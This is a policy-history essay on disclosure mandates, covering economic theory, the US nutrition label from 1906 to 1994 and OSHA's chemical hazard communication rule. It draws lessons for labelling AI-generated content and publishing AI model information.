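# What the history of food and chemical labelling mandates predicts for AI disclosure rules

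## What disclosure mandates are meant to do

A disclosure mandate is a legal duty to publish or display information about a product, process or risk. Such mandates require nutrition panels on packaged food, hazard labels on drums of industrial chemicals and quarterly accounts from listed companies. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), an economics survey, traces US disclosure mandates from the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 through securities law in 1934, consumer credit in 1968 and toxic pollution in 1986.

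A disclosure mandate fixes only what a firm must reveal, and any change after that depends on how customers, investors, workers or campaigners react. Under a safety standard, by contrast, a firm knows which guard to fit to a machine, and under a pollution tax it knows the price of each tonne. Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, call the signal firms get from disclosure "ambiguous". They date the spread of disclosure mandates in American policy to the mid-1980s, after an era of rules and penalties and a shorter one of taxes, subsidies and tradable permits.

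Governments have begun to write two kinds of disclosure mandates for artificial intelligence. One kind covers pictures, video, audio and text that an AI system produced or altered. The European Union and California, among others, require marks on some of this content. A visible disclosure, which California law calls "manifest", is a mark that a person can see or hear, such as a caption or a spoken notice. A latent disclosure is a mark that software can detect, such as metadata or a watermark.

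The other family covers the models themselves, the large trained systems behind chatbots and many other products. Model information is what a developer publishes about a model's training data, test results and risks, and about its own safety procedures. Few members of the public are likely to read it, and the readers who matter are more often business customers, researchers, journalists and regulators.

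### Why good sellers might disclose without a law

Some economists doubt that most disclosure needs a law. The economists Hotz and Xiao credit the argument, known as unravelling, to Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, who arrived at it independently in 1981.

Suppose five firms make jam, in jars that look alike. A buyer who knew the quality of each would pay $2 for the worst, $4, $6 and $8 for the next three, and $10 for the best. Each maker knows what its own jar is worth and can prove it for free. If all five keep quiet, the buyer offers the average, $6, so the $8 and $10 makers do better by proving their quality. Once they do, the buyer knows that a silent maker's jar must be one of the bottom three and offers $4 for it, so the $6 maker discloses too. The two remaining jars are worth $3 on average, so the $4 maker also discloses. Only the $2 jar stays unlabelled, and the buyer offers $2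 for it, so a law requiring labels would tell the buyer nothing new.

The process can stall if disclosure costs money. If a laboratory test and new packaging cost $2.50 a jar, the $8 and $10 makers still gain by disclosing, but the $6 maker would keep only $3.50 a jar after those costs, compared with $4 if it stayed silent. The bottom three makers therefore stay silent, and buyers pay $4 a jar for jam from any of them. A mandate would let buyers tell the three apart, but it would be worth $2.50 a jar only if buyers then made better choices or makers improved their jam.

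If nobody can check the claims, every maker prints "worth $10", the buyer learns nothing and the offer goes back to $6. Dranove and Jin count a seller's own statements as disclosure only where someone can independently verify them. A mandate needs a test, an inspector or a penalty behind it, because a maker can print a false compulsory label as easily as a false voluntary one.

Unravelling also needs buyers who treat silence as bad news. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, gives the example of a furnace salesman with a chart showing that one model costs less over its lifetime. A wary customer wonders what the chart leaves out. If the buyers of jars are not this wary, they keep paying $6 for an unlabelled jar, and the three worst makers have no reason to disclose.

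Real buyers seem fairly unsuspicious of sellers who don't disclose. *TMI?* (Bubb, 2015), a law-review essay, cites a study which found that audiences overrated films that studios had withheld from critics before release. Its better evidence is Alan Mathios's study of salad dressing. Before the US nutrition label became compulsory, producers typically labelled their low-fat dressings but not their fattier ones, which varied considerably in fat. Full unravelling would have led producers to label the leaner of these too. When labels became compulsory, sales of the fattiest dressings fell significantly. Dranove and Jin's survey of the wider evidence finds that unravelling often does not occur in practice.

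### From a label to a changed product

A mandate can therefore reveal facts that a market leaves hidden, but disclosure is only the first step. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) describe an "action cycle" that begins when a firm provides information. In the consumer response, users notice the information, understand it and act differently. In the producer response, the firm notices this change, works out why it happened, and finds it worthwhile to alter its product or practice.

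A model case for disclosure mandates is restaurant hygiene in Los Angeles County, where since 1998 restaurants have had to post a letter grade, A to C, from their latest inspection. The grade condenses about a hundred criteria into something anyone who went to school can understand, and it is posted at the door, where people decide whether to eat there. Restaurant owners watch their revenue closely. Early research found that highly graded restaurants gained revenue, C-graded ones lost it, hygiene improved and fewer people went to hospital with food-related illness.

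Simplicity alone does not explain this. The US government's five-colour scale of terrorist threat was just as simple, and Fung, Graham and Weil judge it a notorious failure because people had nothing definite to do when the colour changed. They apply the same three tests to the information users receive and to the user reactions firms receive: whether the recipients value it, whether it fits the way they already make decisions, and whether they can understand it. A carmaker with a design cycle of three to four years, for example, cannot respond quickly to falling sales of cars that are prone to rolling over, even if it understands why sales are falling.

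A mandate can also change behaviour without doing any good. Shoppers who read the nutrition panel on a packet of cookies might switch to a brand with less sugar but more saturated fat, or switch to a healthier brand but eat twice as much. Neither change would cut heart disease.

Fung, Graham and Weil used published evaluations to rate eight American mandates on how far users and firms had absorbed the information and whether each policy had worked.

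| Mandate | Use by the intended readers | Firms' attention to readers' reactions | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company financial reports | High, with help from analysts and brokers | High | Highly effective |
| Los Angeles restaurant grades | High | High | Highly effective |
| Mortgage lending data | Moderate to high, through community groups and regulators | High during mergers, otherwise low | Highly effective |
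| Nutrition labels | High for some shoppers, low for others | Moderate | Moderately effective |
| Toxic pollution reports | Low | Low to moderate | Moderately effective |
| Workplace chemical hazards | Low for workers, moderate for manufacturers choosing suppliers | Low to moderate | Moderately effective |
| Heart surgery report cards | Low | Low to moderate | Ineffective |
| Notice of plant closures | Low | Low | Ineffective |

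Fung, Graham and Weil think the ratings fit their theory well, and the highest and lowest ratings do. Employers announce a closure sixty days ahead, long after they have decided on it, so nobody's reaction can change the decision. The toxic pollution rating fits less well, because the policy did some good even though hardly any ordinary readers used the reports. The sample also makes disclosure look more effective than it is, because all eight mandates had already attracted a good deal of research. Bubb doubts that close to three-quarters of all mandates work.

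### The case against mandated disclosure

The law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) make the most sweeping attack on disclosure mandates in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*. They found several hundred mandates in the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois, then reviewed the studies of whether such mandates inform people and improve their decisions. Their main cases are loan terms, patients' consent to treatment and the small print of contracts, and they found that disclosure generally fails in all three.

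They think failure is inherent in disclosure mandates. Lawmakers must choose the right facts, firms must assemble and present them honestly, and readers must find, understand and weigh them. A mandate succeeds only if nearly all of this goes right, and the readers' part is the most likely to go wrong. Many people dislike making unfamiliar decisions and want less information about them. Even a diligent reader would face an accumulation problem, because all mandates compete for the same limited attention. Bubb notes that in the book that followed, they counted 49 separate disclosure documents at a typical mortgage closing. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) concludes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

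Part of the harm they have in mind is expense. Johns Hopkins Hospital spent $114,528 setting up the required programme to tell patients about their right to leave instructions for their care. Such costs are largely fixed, so they burden small firms more than large ones. Compulsory warnings also crowd out better information, such as how to manage a chronic illness.

They are not satisfied with simpler disclosures either. On restaurant grades, they contrast the 20% fall in food-borne illness found in Los Angeles with a later study that found no health benefit in San Diego or New York. Nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A, and in New York a restaurant's score in one year had little correlation with its later scores. They take this as a sign that accurate grades are hard to achieve. Bubb answers that the inspections in those two cities were badly designed, and that it would be sensible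 to find out what Los Angeles did differently. His reading seems better, given that the results differed between cities.

A more basic reply is that a mandate may work even when few people read the disclosures. In one version, a few careful readers pressure sellers to treat all customers better. Ben-Shahar and Schneider answer that careful readers are rare and atypical, and that firms can placate them individually. A cable company's contract may bind customers to private arbitration unless they write in to opt out, so the few who read the clause can escape it without helping anyone else. Ben-Shahar and Schneider add that watchdog groups can obtain information without a mandate and often rely on their own product tests.

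The first half of this answer, on careful readers, is strong for contracts, where a firm can treat customers differently. It is much weaker for packaged food, since the maker cannot sell a better recipe only to people who read labels. Ben-Shahar and Schneider limit the careful-reader argument to markets where firms cannot tell careful readers from other customers. The mortgage data look like a counterexample to the second half, on watchdogs. Few borrowers consult the data, but community groups and regulators used banks' mandatory lending disclosures to document racial discrimination, then pressed the banks to change. They had the most leverage when a bank wanted to merge.

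Firms may also respond to a mandate before any consumer reads the disclosure. Fung, Graham and Weil point out that managers worried about market share or reputation sometimes improve a product because they anticipate how customers will react to the facts. In food, this usually means reformulation, a change to the recipe. The studies that Ben-Shahar and Schneider collected provide little evidence about this effect, because they mostly measure whether people understood a disclosure and made better decisions. A mandate could fail completely on those measures and still change the product.

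### Kinds of label and the legal limits on them

A property label states a measurable feature of the product, such as grams of fat or flammability. A process label states how the product was made, such as that a crop was genetically engineered or that an AI system generated an image. An inspector can usually check a property label from the product alone, but may also need the maker's records to check a process label, because identical products can be made in different ways. Process labels also lead to arguments about whether the process should matter to the buyer, and whether a compulsory label implies that it does.

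In the United States, disputes over disclosure mandates often end in court on one of two grounds. One is preemption, in which a higher government's law overrides a lower government's. Congress can preempt state law expressly by saying so in a statute. A court can also find preemption implied, either because state and federal law conflict or because federal law leaves the states no room to regulate. A company that sells nationwide would rather print one label than several, so a federal mandate with a preemption clause can suit an industry that opposed the earlier state mandates.

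The other ground is that the First Amendment limits compelled speech, meaning statements the government forces someone to make. The leading case on commercial disclosures is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require the missing statement. Under *Zauderer*, the government may compel a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what it offers, provided the requirement reasonably relates to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Other mandates generally face a harder test, in which the government must show that the rule directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary.

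Whether the Zauderer test applies to a mandate depends largely on whether the required disclosure is "factual" and "uncontroversial". In 2012 a federal appeals court in Washington struck down a rule that would have put pictures of diseased lungs and similar images on cigarette packets, calling them "unabashed attempts to evoke emotion". Two years later the full court overruled part of that decision's reasoning and held that the test can also cover mandates with purposes other than preventing deception.

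### Where the "nutrition label for AI" came from

Efforts to adapt the food label to AI began with datasets. *The Dataset Nutrition Label* (Holland, Hosny and colleagues, 2018) proposed a standard summary of a dataset for developers to consult before training a model on it. The prototype had seven modules, ranging from a basic description and the data's origin to statistical tests for odd correlations. Earlier, researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Microsoft had designed a "Privacy Nutrition Label" for websites' privacy policies, and a system called Ranking Facts had provided a similar label for algorithms that rank people or institutions.

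The intended readers were data specialists. In an online survey by Holland and colleagues, 74% of respondents said their organisations had no explicit best practices for analysing data before building a model. The team relied largely on surveys as evidence that the food label had succeeded, including one in which more than 80% of consumers reported looking at it. They acknowledged that this research focused on shoppers and provided less evidence about how the food industry had changed.

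Sara Gerke, a law professor, applied the idea to medicine. Gerke (2023), in *"Nutrition Facts Labels" for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning-Based Medical Devices*, imagines a skin-cancer program that misses a melanoma on a Black patient because its developers trained it mainly on images of white skin, a fact missing from its labelling. Her proposed label has eleven kinds of information, including details of the datasets, measured performance and known limitations, and would update itself for devices that keep learning after sale. Gerke (2025), in *A Comprehensive Labeling Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML)-Based Medical Devices*, adds a much shorter second label, modelled on the symbols some countries put on the front of food packets, for users who want the main point at a glance.

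## How the US nutrition label went from voluntary to mandatory, 1906–1994

The first general federal food law in the United States, the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906, prohibited the sale of adulterated or misbranded food across state lines. It punished false statements on labels but did not require firms to list the nutrients in their food. Congress replaced it in 1938 with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces. Under the 1938 Act, a label could also be misleading if it failed to reveal "facts material" to its claims.

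For decades the FDA treated a food as misbranded, or as an illegal drug, if its label implied that eating it could prevent or treat a disease. The Institute of Medicine's *Front-of-Package Nutrition Rating Systems and Symbols* (2012) notes that this policy kept out truthful claims along with harmful ones. In the late 1950s makers of margarine and cooking oil cut the saturated fat in their products and began to promote them as better for the heart. The FDA responded by banning any mention of cholesterol or type of fat on the label.

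The law professor Lisa Heinzerling (2014), in *The Varieties and Limits of Transparency in U.S. Food Law*, writes that rules on the names and identities of foods alone kept the FDA busy through the middle decades of the twentieth century. In an essay for Time, the historian Xaq Frohlich, author of *From Label to Table*, writes that officials in the 1950s and 1960s saw nutrition labelling as "quackery", or as a matter for doctors with sick patients. They came to accept labels, which let the FDA help consumers make their own choices, as medical interest in preventing disease through diet grew and scandals reduced public trust in the government's ability to make private decisions for people.

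### The 1973 panel

In 1973 the FDA introduced a panel headed "Nutrition Information". A firm had to print it only if it added a nutrient to a food or made a claim about the food's nutrients. The FDA based this rule on the 1938 wording about material facts. It reasoned that if a firm made a claim about the vitamin C in its fruit drink, the drink's other nutritional facts, good and bad, became material too.

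The panel listed calories, then grams of protein, carbohydrate and fat. After these came protein, five vitamins, calcium and iron as percentages of a recommended daily allowance. Sodium and saturated fat were optional. This choice of nutrients reflected concern about deficiency, but diet research over the next fifteen years was mostly about excess.

A rule of this kind lets firms with unflattering products stay silent, as sellers of mediocre jam do in the unravelling argument when buyers don't read silence as bad news. In 1978 the FDA, the Department of Agriculture (USDA, which regulates meat and poultry labels) and the Federal Trade Commission (which polices advertising) held hearings on food labelling. The vast majority of comments favoured a mandatory label, but few changes followed for a decade.

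### The dispute over health claims

In 1984 Kellogg, working with the government's National Cancer Institute, used the back of its All-Bran box to link a high-fibre diet to a lower risk of some cancers. The campaign plainly broke the ban on disease claims, but the FDA did nothing. Agency officials then said publicly that they would not prosecute well-founded claims while they worked out a new policy. Other companies followed, and from 1986, advertisements for Puritan, a canola oil, told readers that saturated fat raised their cholesterol and that Puritan had little of it.

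The FDA proposed a permissive rule on health claims in 1987, received many conflicting comments, and replaced it with a stricter proposal in February 1990. In the meantime, firms used words such as "light" and "low" with no fixed meaning. In the law-review article *Be Warned*, Palte describes the nutrition information of the 1980s as optional and often misleading or of doubtful accuracy.

Frohlich blames the 1973 panel for this, arguing that it cleared the way for companies to hype their products. The argument is partly right, because the 1973 policy permitted claims about nutrients, including types of fat, which the FDA had previously prohibited. But the disease claims that caused most of the trouble were still illegal in 1984, and they spread because the FDA chose not to enforce its own rule.

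Some of the claims were informative. The economists Alan Mathios and Pauline Ippolito studied consumers and producers before and after the ban lapsed, starting with breakfast cereal. They found that food producers were an important source of nutrition information, and that the information firms volunteered significantly changed what people bought. Their cereal evidence concerns a claim backed by a national cancer agency, so it is a poor guide to the effects of weaker claims. But it does mean that a law against health claims would do some harm, which Mathios later tried to measure.

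### Why food companies accepted a mandate

In the summer of 1989 Louis Sullivan, the Secretary of Health and Human Services, told the FDA to overhaul the food label. "The grocery store has become a Tower of Babel," he said the following year. Recent reports by the Surgeon General and the National Research Council had provided the scientific basis for the overhaul. Both linked the American diet to heart disease, cancer and strokes, and recommended less fat, cholesterol and sodium. The Surgeon General also called on food companies to put nutrition labels on all their products.

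The 1978 hearings had produced no change. The Institute of Medicine's history attributes the different outcome in 1989 to advances in science and the new dietary advice, the industry's own use of the label, and the entry of state governments into food labelling. State attorneys general had begun to challenge health claims under state consumer laws, which gave national companies a reason to want a single federal rule.

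By 1990 firms also had little to lose if the existing arrangement ended. Their health claims relied on officials' assurances under a proposed rule that the FDA had just withdrawn. Companies whose products really were lighter had no official definition of "light" to set them apart from competitors. A mandate would settle both matters, and many products already carried the 1973 panel.

The Nutrition Labeling and Education Act, signed on 8 November 1990, required food companies to disclose more and in exchange gave them uniform rules. It mandated a standard panel on most packaged food, required the FDA to define terms such as "low" and "light", and legalised health claims that the agency had approved. An express preemption clause displaced state and local laws on misbranded food on a fixed schedule. In the areas the clause covered, a state could keep a labelling requirement if it matched the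 federal one or if the FDA granted an exemption. The clause did not cover warnings about a food's safety, so California could keep requiring its cancer warnings.

The study of state laws that Congress ordered as part of the Act shows how much uniformity mattered to the companies. The committee's report, the Institute of Medicine's *Food Labeling* (1992), thanks ten companies and trade associations, including Kellogg, General Mills, Kraft, Procter & Gamble and Quaker Oats, for information on what uniform rules would cost or save. This is evidence of what they valued after the law had passed, and it fits the bargain in the Act, but it does not record how each firm lobbied beforehand. The committee approved federal control on the condition that the FDA commit money to enforcement and deal promptly with states' petitions, which it considered necessary if states were to go on accepting the agency's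 work as adequate.

When the FDA proposed mandatory nutrition labels in July 1990, it conceded that its power to require them on all foods was open to question. That gave Congress its own reason to legislate, and the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 removed the doubt.

### From the Act to the shelf

Congress gave the FDA twelve months to propose regulations and twenty-four to finish them. If the agency missed the second deadline, the proposals would become law. In November 1991 the FDA published 26 proposals, which drew more than 40,000 written comments. It published the final rules on 6 January 1993, about two months after the deadline. The rules on health claims took effect in May 1993, and the nutrition panel became mandatory in May 1994. The USDA adopted matching rules for processed meat and poultry, which the Act did not cover.

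Labels became compulsory three and a half years after the Act was signed and sixteen years after the 1978 hearings. Restaurant food and some small businesses were exempt.

The FDA originally included a nutrient only if it mattered to public health according to the two major diet reports and a scientific body had set a recommended amount. Total sugars had no recommended amount, so the FDA left them out, but Congress added them. Congress also listed complex carbohydrates, which the FDA dropped because commenters persuaded it that the term had no agreed definition.

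Some commenters wanted the label to show added sugars separately. Opponents answered that the body treats added and natural sugar alike. The FDA rejected the proposal because it checks labels by laboratory analysis, and no laboratory method could tell the two apart. An inspector would have needed the manufacturer's recipe to check the number.

### The panel's design and launch

The 1973 panel had been dull, and FDA commissioner David Kessler worried that no one would notice the new one or "know we've even done anything", according to Burkey Belser, whose design firm the FDA hired. Belser's team set the text in Helvetica, which is easy to read and which most printers had. They indented subgroups, such as saturated fat under total fat, and separated the rows with hairlines. They added the heavy title "Nutrition Facts" and drew a box around the whole panel. Belser described the box as a boundary,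 meaning that manufacturers "could not encroach on public property".

The FDA decided what to put on the nutrition label partly by experiment. Its main addition was the percent Daily Value, which shows how much of a day's reference amount of each nutrient a serving contains. A serving with 5 grams of saturated fat shows 25%, because the daily limit is 20 grams. In the agency's tests, people who couldn't define the measure could still use it to work out which of two products was healthier.

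A multi-million-dollar publicity campaign followed. The baseball pitcher Roger Clemens and the cartoon monkey Curious George appeared in television advertisements, schools and doctors' offices received teaching materials, and FDA leaders went on talk shows. Frohlich reports that critics and shoppers liked the label at once, but that manufacturers' own health messages easily drowned out the public ones when the campaign ended.

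### What the label changed in the supermarket

In FDA telephone surveys in 1996 and 2002, about 70% of adults said they looked at the panel the first time they bought a food. People tend to overstate habits they approve of, so sales figures are better evidence. The Act also created a natural experiment, because on a single date it changed what shoppers could see while the products stayed much the same.

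Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, combined supermarket scanner data from before and after the mandate with the fat content on the labels, and found that sales of the fattiest salad dressings fell. This is consistent with shoppers responding to new information, because most of the fattier dressings had not carried a label before. The fashion for low-fat food in those years may also have contributed. The study covers only salad dressing, and people who gave up a fatty dressing may have eaten the fat in something else.

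The mandate could also remove information from packages. The FDA's health-claim rules barred disease claims on any food with more than a set amount of fat. Cooking oil is pure fat, about 14 grams a serving, so no oil qualified. Canola and olive oil makers could no longer print that their products were better for the heart than other oils. Virtually every oil already had a nutrition label, so in this market the effect of losing the claims can be separated from the effect of mandatory labelling.

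In *The Importance of Nutrition Labeling and Health Claim Regulation on Product Choice* (1998), Mathios found that shoppers moved towards cooking oils with more saturated fat and less monounsaturated fat after the labelling rules took effect, the reverse of what heart research recommended. He used sales from twenty stores of a fairly upscale New York chain, taking one week every four months from October 1992 to October 1994. Two of those weeks fell before the rules took effect and five after. His model explained each oil's market share in each store by its price, promotions, bottle size and fat content, and allowed for fixed differences between stores.

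The two-week baseline is short, and the study has no comparison chain where the claims continued. Defenders of the ban had feared that heart claims would lead people to use more oil, and Mathios did not measure total use. Still, the shops were the same and the oils nearly the same, so a simple alternative explanation is hard to find. The Act helped people avoid the fattiest dressings and probably led some of them to buy a less healthy oil.

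Evidence about the label's effect on whole diets is weaker than evidence about its effect on choices within a product category. Studies found that nutrition information changed what people bought, but purchases of healthier products rose only in some categories. Frohlich thinks the label's greatest effect may have been on producers, who raised fibre and protein and cut saturated fat and sodium, though they often replaced one unhealthy ingredient with another. He treats this as a side effect, largely unrelated to the lack of knowledge the label was meant to cure. But the effect was at least partly intended. According to the Institute of Medicine, the FDA had three purposes in writing the rules: to end confusion, to help consumers choose, and to give companies an incentive to improve their food.

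### Who checked the numbers

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites three facts from Heinzerling's work that critics of the label often repeat: random samples in 1994 found that 48% of products misstated vitamins A and C, the FDA and USDA then stopped random checks, and the FDA won only two injunctions over misleading labels from 1998 to 2008. *Food Labeling* (2008), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, gives the detailed FDA figures. They suggest that the label was more accurate than the 48% implies, but that monitoring was worse.

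The FDA allows calories, fat and sugar to exceed the amount on the label by up to 20%. A naturally occurring vitamin must reach at least 80% of the labelled amount, and an added vitamin must reach 100%. In 1994 and again in 1996, the agency tested 300 randomly chosen products against these limits.

| Share outside the allowed range | 1994 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A | 48% | 47% |
| Vitamin C | 48% | 12% |
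| Iron | 32% | 31% |
| All nutrients tested | 13% | 9% |

In the label's first year, the failure rate was 48% for vitamin A and also 48% for vitamin C. These were among the worst results, and levels of both nutrients vary with soil and weather. Across all nutrients, 87% of values were in range in 1994 and 91% in 1996, so firms did not cheat on a large scale in the two years when the FDA checked properly.

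The FDA did not repeat its tests of nutrition label accuracy after 1996, and its officials told auditors in 2008 that they lacked the resources and had no plans to do so. Between 2000 and 2006 the agency tested 1,651 foods and found 24% in violation. Inspectors had often picked foods because something was obviously wrong, such as a candy bar whose panel listed no fat or sugar, so that rate is not a reliable estimate for ordinary products. The agency could not supply results for 2007 because the person who analysed them had retired.

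The FDA defended its approach by saying that most misleading labels, apart from those that fail to declare allergens, do not pose a high risk to health, and that targeted tests catch more offenders than random ones. Targeting is a reasonable way to spend a small budget on catching offenders, but it doesn't show how accurate labels are overall. The FDA acknowledged that random samples are useful for setting a baseline, and its own baseline was twelve years old by the time of the audit.

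The FDA was short of money throughout. In 2007 its nutrition labelling office had the equivalent of 10.5 full-time staff and $1.3 million for food labelling. Over six years, the number of domestic food firms the agency regulated had grown from about 51,000 to more than 65,000, while the number it inspected had fallen from 14,721 to 14,566.

The two injunctions, which the auditors counted over fiscal years 1998 to 2007, were against Natural Ovens, a bakery with a twenty-year record of breaking FDA rules, and Hi-Tech Pharmaceuticals, a maker of dietary supplements. In both cases the FDA alleged that the company was selling unapproved drugs, so neither was simply a dispute about a wrong number on a nutrition panel. The agency relied more on warning letters and import refusals. It sent 463 warning letters that cited labelling violations between 2002 and 2007, over half of them to supplement makers,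 and turned away about 2,500 lines of imported food a year that had labelling faults. A domestic firm with slightly wrong figures on its label faced little risk from these measures.

Private lawsuits filled little of the gap. Under federal law, only rival food companies can sue over a deceptive label, so consumers must rely on state law. Heinzerling proposed that Congress let ordinary citizens sue, according to The Regulatory Review's *Bringing Transparency Back to U.S. Food Law* (2015). She also wanted agencies to stop assuring the public that labels are accurate, and advised shoppers to read a label as they would a legal document drafted by a stranger.

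### Whether the label kept stronger rules away

Frohlich argues more broadly that a label can forestall the regulation a problem needs, because disclosure is cheap and popular and leaves the industry's practices legal. He quotes the media scholar Michael Schudson, who wrote that disclosure offers government "the least invasive action possible on some social problem". In Frohlich's view, the nutrition panel turned diet into a matter of individual choice and did nothing for people too poor to buy fresh food or living far from a shop that sold it. He points out that diet-related disease kept rising for thirty years after the panel's launch.

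The health trend is weak evidence that the label forestalled stronger measures. Obesity rose, but age-adjusted death rates from heart disease fell, and neither trend shows what would have happened without the label. Better evidence would be a stronger measure that had real support and lost it because of the label, and Frohlich's essay does not identify one for food. In 1990 the realistic alternatives to the federal mandate were the existing muddle of claims and a growing collection of state actions, not a national limit on fat or salt.

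The Act that made the label mandatory also prohibited some of the claims firms could make, strictly enough that olive oil makers stopped making them. The FDA later required firms to list trans fat, and within about a decade it withdrew approval for that fat's main source. That ban might have come sooner without the label.

Frohlich's argument is stronger when applied to the states. The 1990 statute that created the label also contained a preemption clause that deliberately displaced other governments' rules. A state that thought the panel too weak could no longer require a tougher nutrition label on the same packet without the FDA's permission.

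## Chemical hazard labels in the workplace, 1970s–2026

In the 1970s, American factory workers usually had no legal right to know what chemicals they worked with. Some chemical makers printed hazard warnings voluntarily, and in 1976 an industry manual became the basis of a voluntary national labelling standard, according to a timeline by the Society for Chemical Hazard Communication (SCHC). But in 1982 a witness told a federal hearing that most of the patients he saw had no idea how toxic their materials were, and that some knew only a trade name.

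In the 2007 essay *Worker "Right to Know" in 30-Year Retrospect*, O'Reilly, a law professor who took part in negotiating the federal rule, traces the campaign for a legal right to this information to a conversation at a Californian pesticide plant. The plant made DBCP, a pesticide for banana crops. Some workers had had stillborn children and others could not conceive. When their employer did not provide the information they asked for, their union, the Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers, asked its other branches to demand chemical data in their own negotiations. O'Reilly thinks the unions also had an institutional motive. They were losing members and could no longer promise large pay rises, and health was a cause that appealed to legislators and the press.

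The federal government was already working slowly on a rule. In 1974 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which Congress had created in 1970 to set and enforce workplace safety standards, appointed a committee on labelling. The committee reported in 1975 and recommended labels, data sheets and training. OSHA asked for public comments in January 1977 and published a proposal on 16 January 1981, in the last week of the Carter administration. The proposal would have required employers to assess the hazards in their workplaces and put detailed labels on every container, including pipes. The Reagan administration withdrew it on 12 February.

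Unions and their allies turned to states and cities. Oregon had passed a disclosure law in 1977. In 1981, after a campaign by a local coalition of unions and environmental groups, Philadelphia adopted an ordinance that gave residents as well as workers a right to know about toxic chemicals. New Jersey's Worker and Community Right to Know Act followed in 1983. By that November, about twelve states and six local governments had some regulation of this kind, and bills had been proposed in about thirteen more states, according to OSHA's final federal rule, *Hazard Communication* (1983).

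### Why the chemical industry came to want a federal rule

Before the 1981 proposal was withdrawn, Robert Roland, president of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, said it would create "potentially confusing over-labeling", according to a trade report of 5 February 1981. He also called the planned rule "enormously expensive and unnecessarily burdensome" in a letter to the Reagan administration. The Cry Wolf Project's *OSHA Hazard Communication Standard* includes the letter in its collection of industry statements against regulation.

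Companies objected partly because of the cost, since a refinery pipe may carry several chemicals in turn and would need a new label each time. They also feared that labels would reveal their formulas. O'Reilly gives the example of Borden Chemical, which was competing to supply the buff colouring for Coors beer cans and gained a great deal when it learned of one ingredient while visiting a competitor's plant to buy equipment. Specialty chemical makers expected that a compulsory list of ingredients would give every foreign competitor the same advantage.

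In 1982 OSHA published a new proposal and held nineteen days of hearings. The Chemical Manufacturers Association now supported a federal standard, and told OSHA there was "no serious dispute" that well-structured programmes for informing workers were beneficial and cost-effective. The National Paint and Coatings Association explained industry's support most clearly. It said its members faced "50 different chemical hazard warning systems", and asked OSHA to make every effort to ensure that the federal standard preempted state and local ones. In 1984 George Cohen, a lawyer for the United Steelworkers, said that companies that had rejoiced at the idea of less federal regulation were now asking Washington to "Rescue us", a remark reprinted in Remapping Debate's *Caution*.

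Cohen was suing OSHA at the time, but the paint association's own words support his account of the motive. The new proposal was also milder. It covered only manufacturing, whereas the 1981 version would have applied to virtually all businesses that used hazardous substances, according to the Transparency Policy Project's *Disclosing Chemical Hazards to Reduce Workplace Health and Safety Risks*. It also made the chemical's manufacturer responsible for assessing hazards, instead of each employer. The industry therefore dropped its opposition partly because the states had made it expensive to go without a federal rule, and partly because the new proposal would cost less to follow.

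A few firms still opposed any rule. Master Chemical Corporation told the Detroit hearing that customers were already demanding hazard information and that suppliers who refused it would lose business, so a mandate would only take away the advantage responsible firms had earned. This resembles the unravelling argument. OSHA replied with evidence from buyers. Aerospace companies buy chemicals in large volumes and employ people to study them, yet their trade association described the "inefficiency and burden" of trying to get hazard information under a voluntary system. If these companies struggled, smaller customers had little hope of forcing suppliers to disclose.

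OSHA issued the Hazard Communication Standard on 25 November 1983. It gave chemical manufacturers two years to comply and employers two and a half.

### What the courts changed

The Steelworkers challenged the rule as too weak, and New York, Illinois and Massachusetts brought their own challenges. In *United Steelworkers v. Auchter* (1985), the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit upheld most of the standard but sent parts of it back to OSHA.

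One problem was that the rule covered only manufacturing. OSHA had chosen that sector because it had 32% of private-sector jobs in 1978 but 62% of the reported illnesses that chemicals had probably caused. But by OSHA's own figures, manufacturing had only 48% of injuries and illnesses combined in 1976, so slightly more than half of the cases were in workplaces the rule left out. The court told OSHA to extend the standard to other industries unless it could "state reasons why such application would not be feasible".

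The Steelworkers went back to court, and OSHA extended the rule to all industries in August 1987. The White House budget office then blocked parts of the extended rule under a law meant to reduce paperwork. The Supreme Court held in *Dole v. United Steelworkers* (1990) that the law did not let the office block rules that require firms to inform their workers rather than the government. Construction companies had also sued and lost, and the standard applied fully to them from January 1989, fifteen years after OSHA appointed its first committee on the subject.

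The court also narrowed the trade-secret exemption. Under the 1983 rule, a manufacturer could withhold a chemical's name, and outside an emergency only health professionals could ask for it. OSHA's *Hazard Communication* (1986) made the changes the court required. A company can no longer claim secrecy for a chemical's identity if competitors could readily discover it by analysing the product (reverse engineering). Workers and their representatives can also ask for the name if they give a written health-related reason and agree to keep it confidential.

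The industry got much of what it wanted on preemption. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United Steelworkers of Am., AFL-CIO-CLC v. Auchter* (1985), the court held that the federal standard displaced state disclosure laws for manufacturing workers, except in states that ran their own workplace safety programmes with OSHA's approval. The court declined to decide whether state laws were displaced in other sectors, because the standard did not yet cover them.

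New Jersey had no approved programme, and the state Chamber of Commerce asked the courts to strike down all of its right-to-know law. The Chamber argued that federal law preempted the statute and that its disclosure requirements would take companies' trade secrets without due process. The trial judge held that federal law preempted the statute as applied to factory workers. On appeal the state kept its requirement that companies report environmental hazards, because this served the public outside the factory, and lawsuits over the state's container labels continued into the late 1980s. Pennsylvania's law also survived in part. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Manufacturers Association of Tri-County v. Knepper* (1986) reports that the court treated its provisions as separable, so striking down some of them did not invalidate the rest.

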